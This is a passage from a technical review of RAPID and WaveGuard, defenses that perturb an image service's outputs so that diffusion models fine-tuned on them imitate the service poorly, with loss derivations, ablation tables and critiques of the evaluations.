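$$L_{\text{target}}(\Delta\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\|A\,\Delta\theta - d\|^2.$$

Every shift the decoder can produce has the form $A\,\Delta\theta$, so it lies in the column space of $A$. Let $P_A$ be the orthogonal projection onto that space. The part of $d$ outside the space is perpendicular to everything the decoder can produce, so by Pythagoras

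$$L_{\text{target}}(\Delta\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\|A\,\Delta\theta - P_A d\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\|(I-P_A)d\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\|(I-P_A)d\|^2.$$

No choice of $\Delta\theta$ reduces the last term.

A toy case shows how bad this can get. Suppose there are two pictures, each with a latent of one number, and the decoder has a single adjustable weight. Raising the weight by $\Delta\theta$ raises both latents by $\Delta\theta$, so the response map is $(1, 1)$. The targets ask for the first latent to rise by 1 and the second to fall by 1, so $d = (1, -1)$. The loss is

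$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\Delta\theta-1)^2 + (\Delta\theta+1)^2\right] = \Delta\theta^2 + 1.$$

The best update is zero, and the loss stays at 1, the lower bound. Training would leave the decoder unchanged and the images unprotected. A per-image loop avoids this problem because it can move one latent up and the other down.

Now suppose the loss rewards movement in any direction. The average squared shift is $\Delta\theta^2$, so any nonzero update is an improvement. If the visual budget allows a change of up to 0.5 either way, both 0.5 and −0.5 give the maximum reward of 0.25.

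Targets don't always conflict like this. With $d = (3, 1)$, the best unconstrained update is 2, which moves both latents a long way. Targets become a problem when they require a combination of shifts that the decoder cannot produce.

A real decoder has far more weights than the toy one, but it also has far more displacements to match. SDXL, a widely used open generator, represents a 1024-by-1024-pixel picture with 65,536 latent numbers. RAPID's 5,000 training pictures therefore give about 328 million displacements, while a decoder of this type has about 50 million weights. The column space can't have more dimensions than there are weights, so if $d$ pointed in a random direction, about 85% of its squared length would lie outside that space. Real displacements are not random, and Wang and colleagues don't estimate how much of $d$ their decoder can match.

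Rebuffi and colleagues provide independent evidence that a decoder can learn some patterns much more easily than others. They trained a decoder to reproduce pictures that a separate network had watermarked. When that network worked on pixels, the extractor read only 51% of the message bits correctly from the retrained decoder's pictures, while guessing would give 50%. When the network worked on latents, the extractor read 94% correctly. They suspect that a decoder lacks the capacity to reproduce the fine pixel patterns. Both watermarks varied from picture to picture, so a decoder can learn picture-specific patterns if they are of a kind it can produce.

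Rewarding the decoder directly for a readable message also restored the pixel watermark, raising its accuracy to 93%. But it lowered image quality, a drawback for a service, with FID rising from 10.8 to 17.1.

### Rewarding any movement

RAPID's main term follows the lesson of the toy case. It has no external target, and compares each protected picture's latent only with the latent of the same picture from the original decoder. In the linear model the loss is

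$$L_{\text{self}}(\Delta\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\|A\,\Delta\theta\|^2.$$

Wang and colleagues call this self-referenced latent maximization. If the visual budget simply limited the length of $\Delta\theta$, the best update would be the leading singular vector of $A$, the direction in weight space that produces the largest total response.

The same algebra had already produced strong shared perturbations for classifiers. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) looked for a single pattern that would mislead a classifier when added to almost any photograph. They stacked the derivative matrices for 64 photographs and searched for the pattern that most disturbed one of the classifier's hidden layers. With each color value changed by at most 10 levels out of 255, the best patterns changed the predicted label for 44% to 60% of 50,000 test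 photographs, depending on the classifier. A pattern found from only 16 photographs reached 56%. RAPID shares only the weight update, so its pattern can vary with the picture, which should make its task easier in one respect.

In the toy case, the loss is $-\Delta\theta^2$, which has zero slope at $\Delta\theta = 0$, so gradient descent starting from the original decoder would never change it. The surrogate's VAE happens to prevent this. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent number and then draws a random sample, so two encodings of the same picture differ slightly, and this difference gives the first update a direction.

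### The argument about timesteps and noise

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth have no target latent, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them. They are designed to raise the denoiser's error, which depends on a random noise level $t$ and a random noise sample $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why these losses are weak in a shared decoder.

Each pair of a noise level and a noise sample gives a different loss curve, and there are about 1,000 noise levels and infinitely many samples. An update that raises the error for one pair may lower it for another. Wang and colleagues reason that a good update has to succeed for all pairs, so the reachable set is the intersection of the sets for the individual pairs and shrinks as more pairs are included.

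The intersection doesn't follow from their own definition of this loss, which is an average over the pairs and can improve even when some of its terms get worse. Suppose that an update of size $\Delta\theta$ raises the error by $\Delta\theta$ for one pair and lowers it by $\Delta\theta/2$ for another. Every nonzero update harms one of them, so the intersection is almost empty, yet the average error rises by $\Delta\theta/4$. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn that an update might concentrate the damage on a few pairs or pictures, which is a reasonable but different worry.

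Random sampling also makes the gradients noisy, but the per-image versions have the same problem, and RAPID's 25,000 updates should average out much of the noise. The argument about timesteps is best read as a heuristic.

Wang and colleagues prove only the lower bound on the target loss, and it holds exactly only in the linear model. They don't test how well that model describes the decoder at the end of training. Their claim that the self-referenced loss has the largest reachable set rests on a conceptual drawing. Comparing the sets at the same $\tau$ can't confirm or refute the claim, because the losses use different scales. The target loss is always at least zero and the self-referenced loss is always at most zero, so at $\tau = 0$ the self-referenced set includes every permitted update, even one that changes nothing.

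### What each loss achieved in a shared decoder

Wang and colleagues tested their reasoning by training one decoder with each loss under the same visual budget. The service model was PixArt, an open generator, which produced pictures from captions of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The surrogate was SSD-1B, a small version of SDXL. They encoded each protected picture with SSD-1B and measured the latent gap, which is the squared distance between its latent and the clean picture's. They then decoded the protected picture's latent with SSD-1B. The last three columns show how far that reconstruction was from the clean picture.

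| Loss used to train the decoder | Latent gap | PSNR | LPIPS | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original decoder) | 1.93 | 60.74 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 28.88 | 39.07 | 0.0446 | 1.18 |
| AdvDM | 30.50 | 35.56 | 0.0431 | 1.48 |
| PhotoGuard | 37.63 | 36.35 | 0.0254 | 1.36 |
| Glaze | 41.50 | 34.41 | 0.0953 | 1.91 |
| Nightshade | 63.01 | 29.19 | 0.1335 | 3.47 |
| Latent maximization only | 115.24 | 31.94 | 0.1365 | 2.80 |
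| RAPID | 103.55 | 27.89 | 0.2086 | 7.17 |

Latent maximization produced about three times the latent gap of PhotoGuard's loss and almost twice that of Nightshade's. This fits the prediction that a loss without targets suits a shared decoder better. The original decoder's gap of 1.93 probably comes from the encoder's random sampling.

The order of the three target losses fits less well with the idea that disagreement among targets was the main obstacle. PhotoGuard's decoder had the same black target for every picture, while Glaze's had a Van Gogh version of each picture and Nightshade's had a changing set of photographs of people. If that idea were right, the single target should have been the easiest to approach, but it produced the smallest gap of the three. This may be because the target was black, which was also the weaker target in the *Mist* experiments.

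The study also doesn't report results for the same losses optimized image by image, so it can't show how much the shared decoder weakened them. It also doesn't report how much of the visual budget each decoder used. PhotoGuard's reconstructions had an LPIPS distance of 0.025, about half of the 0.05 allowed for the released pictures, so its decoder may have changed the pictures less than it could have. In the toy case, conflicting targets would have that effect, but a poorly tuned training run would produce the same result.

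The test conditions also strongly favored the defender, because the service and the surrogate appear to share one VAE, which would mean the decoder learned to disturb its own VAE's encoder. Gupta, Jaddipal and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Knowledge Distillation Of Stable Diffusion XL Using Layer Level Loss*, made SSD-1B by removing layers from SDXL's denoiser, and kept SDXL's VAE frozen while they trained the rest. PixArt's model repository has "sdxlvae" in its name. Of the four service models in the main RAPID tests, only Shuttle 3 comes from another family. Its Hugging Face model card names Flux.1 Schnell as its base.

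The reconstruction columns probably compare the reconstruction of the protected picture with the reconstruction of the clean one, although Wang and colleagues say that they compare each reconstruction with the clean picture itself. Under their description, the original decoder's PSNR of 60.74 would mean an average error of about a quarter of one color level out of 255. *SDXL* (2023) reports that the same VAE reconstructs small photographs at only 24.7 decibels. Generated pictures may be easier to reconstruct than photographs, but hardly by that much. The ranking of the losses means the same under either comparison.

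### When the latent moves but the picture doesn't

Latent maximization produced the largest latent gap, but its reconstructions had a color difference of 2.80, compared with 3.47 for Nightshade, whose latent gap was only about half as large. Wang and colleagues call this the latent shortcut, where training produces shifts that are large in the latent but nearly invisible after decoding.

The shortcut exists because a decoder is more sensitive to some latent directions than others. Suppose a shift of 1 in one direction changes the decoded picture as much as a shift of 10 in another. Optimizing a loss that measures only the length of the shift will favor the second direction if a larger shift there causes the same visible change in the released picture.

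According to Wang and colleagues, autoencoders also tend to pull altered inputs back toward ordinary pictures. The work on Stable Signature supports this. When Fernandez and colleagues passed watermarked pictures through the same autoencoder that had produced them, the watermark disappeared and the PSNR stayed above 29. Removing the watermark with other autoencoders damaged the pictures more.

The shortcut wastes part of the visible change that a defender can allow in each image. A latent diffusion substitute usually keeps its original decoder, and if that decoder hardly responds to the shift, the substitute's pictures will look close to normal even though it has learned the wrong latents.

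RAPID therefore adds a term that follows the perturbation all the way through the surrogate's VAE. With $\hat{D}$ for the surrogate's decoder, it is

$$L_{\text{color}} = \Delta E_{00}\left(\hat{D}(\hat{E}(\tilde{x})),\; x\right),$$

where $\Delta E_{00}$ is the CIEDE2000 color difference. Training raises this value and, at the same time, keeps the color difference between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$ low. The decoder has to find changes that a customer barely sees and that the surrogate's VAE makes much larger.

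The term worked as intended in the motivating study. RAPID's latent gap shrank by about a tenth, while the color difference after reconstruction rose from 2.80 to 7.17. For the same service model and dataset, the released pictures differed from clean ones by only 1.55. The typical change to a color value grew from about 4 levels in the released picture to about 10 after a pass through the surrogate.

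### The full loss and the training loop

The complete loss combines three terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = 1000\,L_{\text{vis}} - \tfrac{10}{11}\,L_{\text{latent}} - \tfrac{1}{11}\,L_{\text{color}}.$$

$L_{\text{latent}}$ is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's latents for the protected and clean pictures. Training increases the latent and color terms because they have minus signs. The visual loss $L_{\text{vis}}$ is an equally weighted sum of four penalties, each of which is zero until its measure passes a threshold.

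| Measure on the released picture | What it limits | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000, whole picture | Overall color shift | 2.0 |
| LPIPS | Changes in structure and texture | 0.05 |
| Increase in total variation, the differences between neighboring pixels | Added noise | 0.01 |
| CIEDE2000 in patches of 64 by 64 pixels | Local color blotches | 3.0 |

Because the penalties have a weight of 1,000, even a small excess adds a lot to the loss. An LPIPS distance of 0.06 adds 10, and an average color difference of 2.1 adds 100. The penalties are zero below the thresholds, so the decoder can change the picture up to those limits to disturb the surrogate. Unlike the tanh layer in WaveGuard, the penalties don't limit the change to any single pixel, and they guarantee nothing about pictures outside the training set.

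Training proceeds as follows.

1. The provider generates 5,000 pictures with its own service model and runs them through the service's encoder to get training latents.
2. It copies the original decoder. The copy is the only network that training changes.
3. For each latent, the original decoder produces the clean picture $x$ and the copy produces $\tilde{x}$.
4. The four penalties compare $\tilde{x}$ with $x$.
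5. The surrogate encodes both pictures, which gives the latent term, and decodes the latent of $\tilde{x}$, which gives the color term.
6. Backpropagation runs through the surrogate into the copy and updates its weights. The loop then returns to step 3 with the next latent.

A vision-language model wrote the prompts for step 1 by captioning pictures in a public dataset, so the training pictures resemble the service's real output on that subject. Wang and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Step 5 can cover several encoders at once if there are several surrogates.

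The published weights make a point of color difference worth only a tenth of a point of latent gap. On the scale of the motivating study, the decoder trained for latent maximization alone would score 105.0 on RAPID's disruption terms, and RAPID's own decoder only 94.8. The color term should therefore have had almost no influence, but it plainly did. Training may have used rescaled latents, as diffusion models usually do. With SDXL's standard factor of 0.13, RAPID's decoder would score 2.2 and the other decoder 2.0. The paper doesn't specify the scale, so anyone reproducing RAPID may have to find the balance by experiment.

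### Which terms matter

To test the disruption terms, Wang and colleagues trained decoders with different combinations of them and trained a substitute on each decoder's pictures. PixArt was again the service model and SSD-1B was both the surrogate and the substitute, but the pictures were of animal faces. Lower QAlign and higher FID mean a worse substitute.

| Disruption terms | QAlign | FID |
|---|---|---|
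| None (clean-trained substitute) | 3.10 | 60.1 |
| Latent and color (RAPID) | 1.59 | 132.6 |
| Latent only | 2.00 | 101.7 |
| Color only | 2.03 | 91.5 |
| Latent and L2 (pixel distance) | 2.31 | 90.6 |
| Latent and LPIPS | 2.55 | 102.1 |

Each of RAPID's two terms alone achieved more than 70% of the QAlign drop produced by both together, so the shortcut weakens latent maximization without making it ineffective. Combining the terms has a clearer advantage in FID, where the latent term alone produced 57% of the full increase and the color term alone produced 43%.

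In the last two rows, adding LPIPS or L2 made the QAlign score worse for the defender. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that latent maximization falls short because the shift fades in reconstruction. If that were the reason, rewarding any visible change in the reconstruction should help. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that color is the right measure.

Chance is another possible explanation. LPIPS and L2 values are tiny compared with the latent gap, so with a weight of 1/11 they would have almost no influence, and both runs should have matched the latent-only result. The LPIPS run did match it on FID, at 102.1 against 101.7, but its QAlign was 0.55 higher. Unless Wang and colleagues changed the weights for these runs, which they don't mention, QAlign may vary by half a point from one training run to the next. That is more than the color term's measured contribution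 of 0.41, and a few repeated runs of each version would show whether that contribution is real. The motivating study gives better evidence that the term works, because it measured the color difference after reconstruction directly and found that it more than doubled.

Training the decoder beyond the first epoch or two did little further damage to the substitute models. Their images showed color shifts, noise and grid-like patterns from early on, and later epochs changed these defects only slightly. The most damaging epoch depended on the metric. QAlign was lowest at epoch 7 (1.45), FID was highest at epoch 8 (151.1), and the aesthetic score was lowest at epoch 0, the first one recorded. This spread looks more like random variation than steady improvement, so a provider could perhaps train for much less than the five epochs used in the main tests.

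The visual penalties made a larger and more consistent difference. Wang and colleagues added them one at a time on CelebA and compared the released images with clean ones.

| Visual penalties | LPIPS | SSIM | CIEDE2000 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.376 | 0.647 | 1.940 | 28.73 |
| Color and LPIPS | 0.046 | 0.768 | 1.903 | 33.14 |
| Color, LPIPS and total variation | 0.046 | 0.857 | 1.850 | 34.76 |
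| All four | 0.043 | 0.900 | 1.551 | 36.34 |

With the color penalty alone, the decoder kept the average color difference just under the limit of 2.0 but damaged the pictures in ways the limit didn't cover. For example, it could add a lot of fine noise with little effect on the average color difference. The LPIPS penalty removed most of that damage. Limiting total variation then raised SSIM from 0.768 to 0.857 without affecting LPIPS, which suggests that LPIPS had missed some remaining noise. The patch penalty mainly improved color, because the average over a whole picture can stay low despite a strong tint in one corner.

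Wang and colleagues also tried limiting LPIPS, structural similarity or the largest pixel change on its own, but pictures that met the chosen limit still had visible tints, blotches or noise. Per-image tools such as Glaze need only one such limit, but the shared decoder apparently introduces distortions that a single measure doesn't capture. Each added penalty also narrows the set of permitted updates, and the ablation doesn't report how well the pictures protected the service at each stage, so it is unknown how much protection was lost in improving the pictures.

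## Whether protected images make the substitute worse and still look right to users

With both 2026 defenses, a substitute trained on protected pictures scores worse than the same substitute trained on clean ones, by a wide margin with RAPID and a moderate one with WaveGuard. By the usual measures, the released pictures are close to the originals. It is much less clear that either defense would stop a rival from building a good copy. In nearly all of RAPID's tests, the substitute was a better model before it trained on any of the service's pictures than afterward. Neither paper reports asking people what they thought of the released pictures.

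### RAPID's sixteen settings

Wang and colleagues combined four service models (SSD-1B, PixArt, SDXL and Shuttle 3) with four subjects: animal faces, Pokémon, celebrity portraits and landscapes. In each setting they trained a protected decoder, used it to generate pictures for 500 prompts, and fine-tuned SSD-1B on those pictures to make the substitute. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The matrices had rank 4, which leaves the model little room to change, and they were trained for two passes over the 500 pictures. The substitute then generated pictures for 500 new prompts on the same subject.

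The table gives QAlign scores for image quality. The first number in each cell is for the substitute trained on clean images, and the second is for the substitute trained on protected images.

| Service model | Animal faces | Pokémon | Portraits | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-1B | 3.02 → 1.84 | 2.95 → 1.93 | 3.97 → 1.95 | 4.17 → 1.76 |
| PixArt | 3.10 → 1.59 | 3.68 → 1.45 | 4.18 → 1.91 | 4.32 → 1.74 |
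| SDXL | 3.61 → 1.64 | 4.22 → 2.78 | 4.26 → 2.03 | 4.21 → 2.59 |
| Shuttle 3 | 3.56 → 1.50 | 4.33 → 1.77 | 4.57 → 1.81 | 4.61 → 2.18 |
| *SSD-1B before any training* | *4.63* | *4.62* | *4.91* | *4.51* |

RAPID lowered the score in every setting, by 1.0 to 2.8 points (2.0 on average). The sample pictures show stripes in the background and strong color shifts. With PixArt as the service, the aesthetic score also fell by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

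Each setting seems to have had only one training run, and the paper gives no error bars. The losses from two rival methods, AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth, did almost nothing in a shared decoder, so their substitutes are close to repeat runs of the clean one and give a rough check on the noise. On the first three subjects, 23 of their 24 QAlign scores were within 0.32 of the clean-trained score, and the other was 0.58 below it. RAPID's smallest drop was 1.02, so its effect on QAlign is real.

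Shuttle 3 probably has a different VAE from the substitute's. RAPID's average drop there was 2.45, the largest of the four, so the defense doesn't need the service and the substitute to share a VAE. It may still need the surrogate and the substitute to share one. SSD-1B seems to have been both the surrogate and the substitute throughout the main tests, so the defender in effect knew which encoder the copier would use.

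The results for FID are less consistent. On animal faces with SSD-1B as the service, RAPID raised it from 40.1 to only 48.7, while Glaze's loss raised it to 49.3 and AdvDM's to 86.7. AdvDM's figure is odd, because the same substitute had a slightly better PickScore and aesthetic score than the one trained on clean images. On Pokémon with SDXL, Glaze's FID was again higher than RAPID's, at 77.7 against 76.5. On animal faces with SDXL, four of the five rival methods gave a lower FID than clean training, by 3 to 12 points. There is no reason to expect a defense to improve the substitute, so differences of about ten points are probably noise.

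FID's bias at small sample sizes can be large. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated medical scans, compared one generator with the same real data at several sample sizes, and FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample grew twentyfold. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) reports that the bias also differs between models, so changing the sample size can reverse which of two models scores better. RAPID's large FID increases, such as from 60 to 133 on animal faces with PixArt, are unlikely to come from this bias. For the PixArt tests, Wang and colleagues also report KID, a similar distance without the sample-size bias, and RAPID's substitute had the worst KID on all four subjects.

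### Other subjects, recipes and starting models

A provider can't train a decoder for every subject its customers might request. Wang and colleagues took a decoder trained only on animal faces and used it to generate the other three subjects. The substitutes scored 2.02 on Pokémon, 1.78 on landscapes and 1.75 on portraits. If PixArt was the service, as in most of the paper's side tests, decoders trained on those subjects had given 1.45, 1.74 and 1.91, so the animal-face decoder lost almost nothing on two of the three. This is some of the best evidence for RAPID, but the paper gives no fidelity scores for these pictures, and the visual limits applied only to the training pictures, which were all of animals.

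Changing how the substitute learns, or which model it starts from, matters more. The first row below repeats the main result for animal faces with PixArt as the service. The paper reports the same setting for the last two rows but doesn't specify the setting for the other three recipes.

| Change from the main test | Clean-trained QAlign | RAPID-trained QAlign | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
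| All weights trained | 3.30 | 2.58 | 0.72 |
| SVDiff | 3.32 | 2.59 | 0.73 |
| Custom Diffusion | 1.76 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| PixArt as the substitute | 3.27 | 2.74 | 0.53 |
| SDXL as the substitute | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 |

RAPID still lowered quality every time, but the drop was roughly a third to a little over half as large as in the main test. SVDiff, which adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices, also gave a slightly better FID after training on protected pictures (53.1, against 57.1 for clean ones). The two values are close enough to be a tie, but even a tie means the defense failed on FID. Custom Diffusion, a personalization method that retrains a small part of the denoiser, adds little evidence either way because its substitute was already very poor when trained on clean pictures, with a QAlign of 1.76 and an FID of 179.

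The row for training all the weights is closest to a serious copying effort, since Chen and colleagues trained Janus-4o that way, and there RAPID had about half of its usual effect. The SDXL row shows another weakness of the defense, because choosing a better free checkpoint more than made up for the protection. A copier who started from SDXL and trained on protected pictures got a higher score (3.45) than one who started from SSD-1B and trained on clean ones (3.10).

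In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already found similar sensitivity. Glaze protected pictures much less well when they replaced its developers' fine-tuning script with a standard one. The two scripts differed mainly in library, model and settings, and the standard script included nothing meant to defeat Glaze.

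All the substitutes in the table probably use SDXL's VAE. Wang and colleagues concede that a perturbation computed with one surrogate transfers poorly to a substitute with a VAE very different from the surrogate's. They propose training the decoder against several surrogates at once, because most public generators use VAEs from a few families. When they tried this with SSD-1B and FLUX.2 klein (an open model from another family) as the substitutes, both produced visibly damaged pictures. But they give only sample pictures without scores, and these don't show what happens when the substitute's VAE family is not represented among the surrogates.

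The choice of test prompts could also matter. *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth worked when the test prompt matched the training prompt and weakened when it didn't. RAPID's test prompts are new but always on the subject of the training pictures. WaveGuard's test prompts are ten phrases such as "a painting in the style of sks", almost the same as the phrase its substitutes were trained on. A copier wants a model that can draw many things, and neither paper shows whether the damage spreads beyond what the substitute was trained on.

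### WaveGuard trades protection for fidelity

Gao and colleagues tested a narrower kind of copying. For each of 28 painters in the WikiArt collection, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four to six paintings and treated the result as the service. They used it to generate pictures in the painter's style and altered those pictures with each defense. They then trained the substitute, a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the altered pictures, using either DreamBooth for 400 steps or textual inversion. Every defense could change each color value by at most 8/255. A lower CSD is better for the provider.

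| Defense | PSNR | LPIPS | CSD, DreamBooth | ArtFID, DreamBooth | CSD, textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.830 | 17.8 | 0.792 |
| Mist | 33.1 | 0.144 | 0.460 | 30.3 | 0.440 |
| CosAttack | 30.5 | 0.208 | 0.539 | 24.5 | 0.504 |
| AdvWM | 34.6 | 0.102 | 0.628 | 23.7 | 0.439 |
| WaveGuard | 36.2 | 0.089 | 0.640 | 24.9 | 0.500 |

WaveGuard kept the pictures closest to the originals but, as measured by CSD, protected style least under DreamBooth. It reduced CSD by 0.190, about half of Mist's 0.370. It did better with textual inversion, where its reduction was 83% of Mist's. ArtFID ranks WaveGuard higher, second to Mist under DreamBooth. In a separate test on real paintings, WaveGuard had the best ArtFID of the four defenses and the worst CSD, so the ranking depends on the style measure.

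Gao and colleagues fairly describe WaveGuard as aiming for fidelity and speed rather than the greatest possible damage. But the comparison at 8/255 mixes the effect of the method with the size of the change, since Mist's changes are about twice as large in mean squared error. One result in the paper allows a rough estimate of how the two would compare if they altered the images equally. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the substitute, raising WaveGuard's limit from 8/255 to 12/255 increased the drop in CSD from 0.182 to 0.263. If the perturbation grew in proportion to the limit, WaveGuard's PSNR would be about 32.7, slightly below Mist's. WaveGuard would then have about 70% of Mist's effect at similar fidelity and in a tiny fraction of the computing time, a tradeoff a provider might well accept.

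The protection also works on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with almost the same drop as on 1.5. But the two versions have compatible autoencoders, so the test mainly changes the denoiser. WaveGuard has no published result for a substitute with a substantially different encoder.

In three separate experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gao and colleagues found that WaveGuard lowered CSD by 0.190, 0.181 and 0.246 compared with unprotected pictures, so the effect itself is not in doubt. The difference of 0.012 between AdvWM and WaveGuard under DreamBooth is not meaningful.

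The averages over 28 painters may hide large differences between them. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six per-image methods to 300 artworks and found that the same method at the same strength protected some works well and others hardly at all. Protection varied more between works than between training runs, and works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. A provider that sells many styles would want to know which ones WaveGuard protects poorly.

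Kang and colleagues also had five people judge when a defense has worked. Their lower threshold is the point at which about half of the imitations have lost the style or are too distorted to use. When every artwork was protected with the same method and strength, bringing 90% of them to that threshold, as measured by CSD, required an average LPIPS distance of 0.225. WaveGuard's distance is 0.089 and RAPID's is under 0.05. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result makes it doubtful that a perturbation faint enough for paying customers to accept can protect most styles well.

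### Do the released pictures look right?

Wang and colleagues compared 500 protected pictures in each setting with what the original decoder would have produced.

| Measure | Range over the 16 settings | Limit set in training |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.040 to 0.047 | 0.05 |
| CIEDE2000 | 1.55 to 1.93 | 2.0 |
| SSIM | 0.848 to 0.929 | none |
| PSNR | 33.4 to 36.4 dB | none |

The first two rows mostly confirm that training worked as intended, since nothing in training pushed the decoder to stay far below those limits. The numbers are also averages, so with a mean color difference of 1.93 and a limit of 2.0, some pictures probably crossed the limit. The paper doesn't report how many.

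Published thresholds differ on whether a CIEDE2000 difference of 1.9 is visible. *Physically Plausible Spectral Reconstruction*, an imaging paper, treats a difference of 1 as just noticeable, while *Colour Calibration of a Head Mounted Display for Colour Vision Research* treats anything below 2 as unnoticeable. Dentists have studied the question carefully because crowns have to match the neighboring teeth. *Harmonizing color measurements in dentistry using translucent tooth-colored materials* uses 0.8 as the point where half of observers see a difference and 1.8 as the point where half still accept it. RAPID's color difference exceeds 1.8 in 11 of the 16 settings. But in *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs*, dentists and patients noticed a difference only at about 2.3, which RAPID's average difference never reaches.

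None of these thresholds applies directly to pictures, because they mostly concern plain patches of color, whereas RAPID's figure is an average over every pixel of a detailed image. For the same average, fine noise can be much harder to see than a uniform tint, and a change concentrated in one part of the picture may be easier to see.

The defenders can fairly answer that customers never see the clean version. Someone comparing the two crowns sees both, but a customer who asks for a landscape gets one picture and will take a faint tint for the model's style. RAPID's PSNR and SSIM scores are also reasonable, though its training did not target them. However, Wang and colleagues themselves found that a decoder can score well on one visual measure and still produce obvious blotches. Using four measures makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so only human viewers can settle whether the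 protected images look right.

It isn't difficult to ask users whether protected images look right. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) describes an online form in which 53 people ranked protected pictures by how natural they looked and by how strong the protection was. The *Glaze* survey showed artists three levels of perturbation. Nearly a third of them would have used a plainly visible level because they feared losing their style to imitators. A service's customers don't have that reason to tolerate visible changes, so the survey's method is useful here but its numbers don't carry over.

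Neither paper covers what customers do with a picture afterward. Many edit it, and a latent diffusion editor begins by passing the picture through a VAE encoder. With RAPID, that step brings out the damage. In the motivating study, one pass through the surrogate's VAE made the color difference more than four times as large. A paying customer who opens a protected portrait in an editor built on a similar VAE could therefore get the stripes and color shifts meant for the copier. WaveGuard pulls latents toward a black-and-white target, which is how PhotoGuard stops people from editing photographs. A provider would have to exempt its own editing tools, for example by keeping the clean latent of each picture, but could do nothing about anyone else's tools.

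### A substitute that was better before it trained

The last row of the first table gives the scores of SSD-1B as publicly released. In 15 of the 16 settings, training on *clean* pictures from the service lowered the model's QAlign score. The exception is landscapes from Shuttle 3, where the score rose from 4.51 to 4.61.

The SSD-1B row is the most revealing because the service and the substitute start as the same model. If training only made the substitute imitate the service, its score should have stayed the same, but on animal faces it dropped from 4.63 to 3.02. Something in the process, perhaps the learning rate or the small number of pictures, damages the model even when it already matches the service.

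The experiment shows that RAPID's pictures are worse training material than clean ones. It doesn't show that RAPID prevented a successful copy, because by this measure even the clean pictures didn't produce one. A copier who compared the three models would keep the free download and discard both trained ones. By contrast, Janus-4o and Echo-4o, which came from actual copying projects, both improved on the models they started from.

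Both substitutes were trained with the same recipe, so the difference between them must come from the images. Defenders could argue that images that harm a poorly trained substitute should also harm a well-trained one, but this is a prediction, and the size of the harm could change a lot. A recipe that already degrades a model may magnify any flaw in the data, and the weaker effects with other recipes and substitutes suggest that the size of the harm varies with the setup.

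Second, QAlign might not measure what the substitute did learn. The aesthetic score gives some support for this. Training on clean pictures from Shuttle 3 raised SSD-1B's score from 5.85 to 6.25 on animal faces and from 6.04 to 6.36 on portraits, so it may have picked up some of Shuttle 3's polish. Training on RAPID's pictures lowered the scores to 5.36 and 5.28, below those of the untouched model. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that the defense took away a gain. However, PickScore fell in the same clean-trained substitutes, and the paper gives no FID for the untouched model, which might have shown whether clean training made its pictures more like the service's.

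WaveGuard's test is better in this respect. The made-up word "sks" gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 no information about a painter, so a CSD of 0.830 after clean training probably reflects a style that the substitute learned. But Gao and colleagues don't report the untouched model's score either. If it were 0.40, WaveGuard's 0.640 would mean that the substitute learned more than half as much from protected images as from clean ones. If it were 0.60, the substitute would have learned only about a sixth as much.

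Kang and colleagues avoid this problem with a protection score that has both ends fixed. For a style measure $m$, it amounts to

$$s = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{protected}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{untouched}}}.$$

The score is 0 when the model trained on protected images imitates as well as the one trained on clean images, and 1 when it does no better than the model before training. Under the two guesses above, WaveGuard would score 0.44 or 0.83. RAPID's QAlign results for animal faces with PixArt give a score of −0.99, which is meaningless because the formula's denominator assumes that training on clean images improved the model.

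### Rivals in borrowed form

RAPID beat the five competing methods on QAlign, where lower is better for the defense. With PixArt as the service, RAPID scored 1.59, 1.45, 1.91 and 1.74 on the four subjects, while the best competing method on each scored 2.30, 2.22, 3.13 and 3.13. But the competing methods were again shared decoders trained with each method's loss, and Wang and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show whether the original methods fail at their own task.

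AdvDM, Anti-DreamBooth and PhotoGuard do make imitations worse in their original form, which alters each image separately. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested eight such methods on the same sets of faces and paintings. On faces, the imitations had an FID of 200 without protection, 344 with AdvDM, 356 with the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth and 363 with PhotoGuard. In RAPID's portrait test with PixArt, by contrast, decoders trained with AdvDM's and Anti-DreamBooth's losses left the substitute with slightly better QAlign scores than clean training did. Ye and colleagues allowed far more visible changes, with an average LPIPS of about 0.27, so their results don't show that the original methods would beat RAPID at 0.05. They do show that these methods did poorly in RAPID's comparison because it used their losses to train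 decoders instead of altering each image separately.

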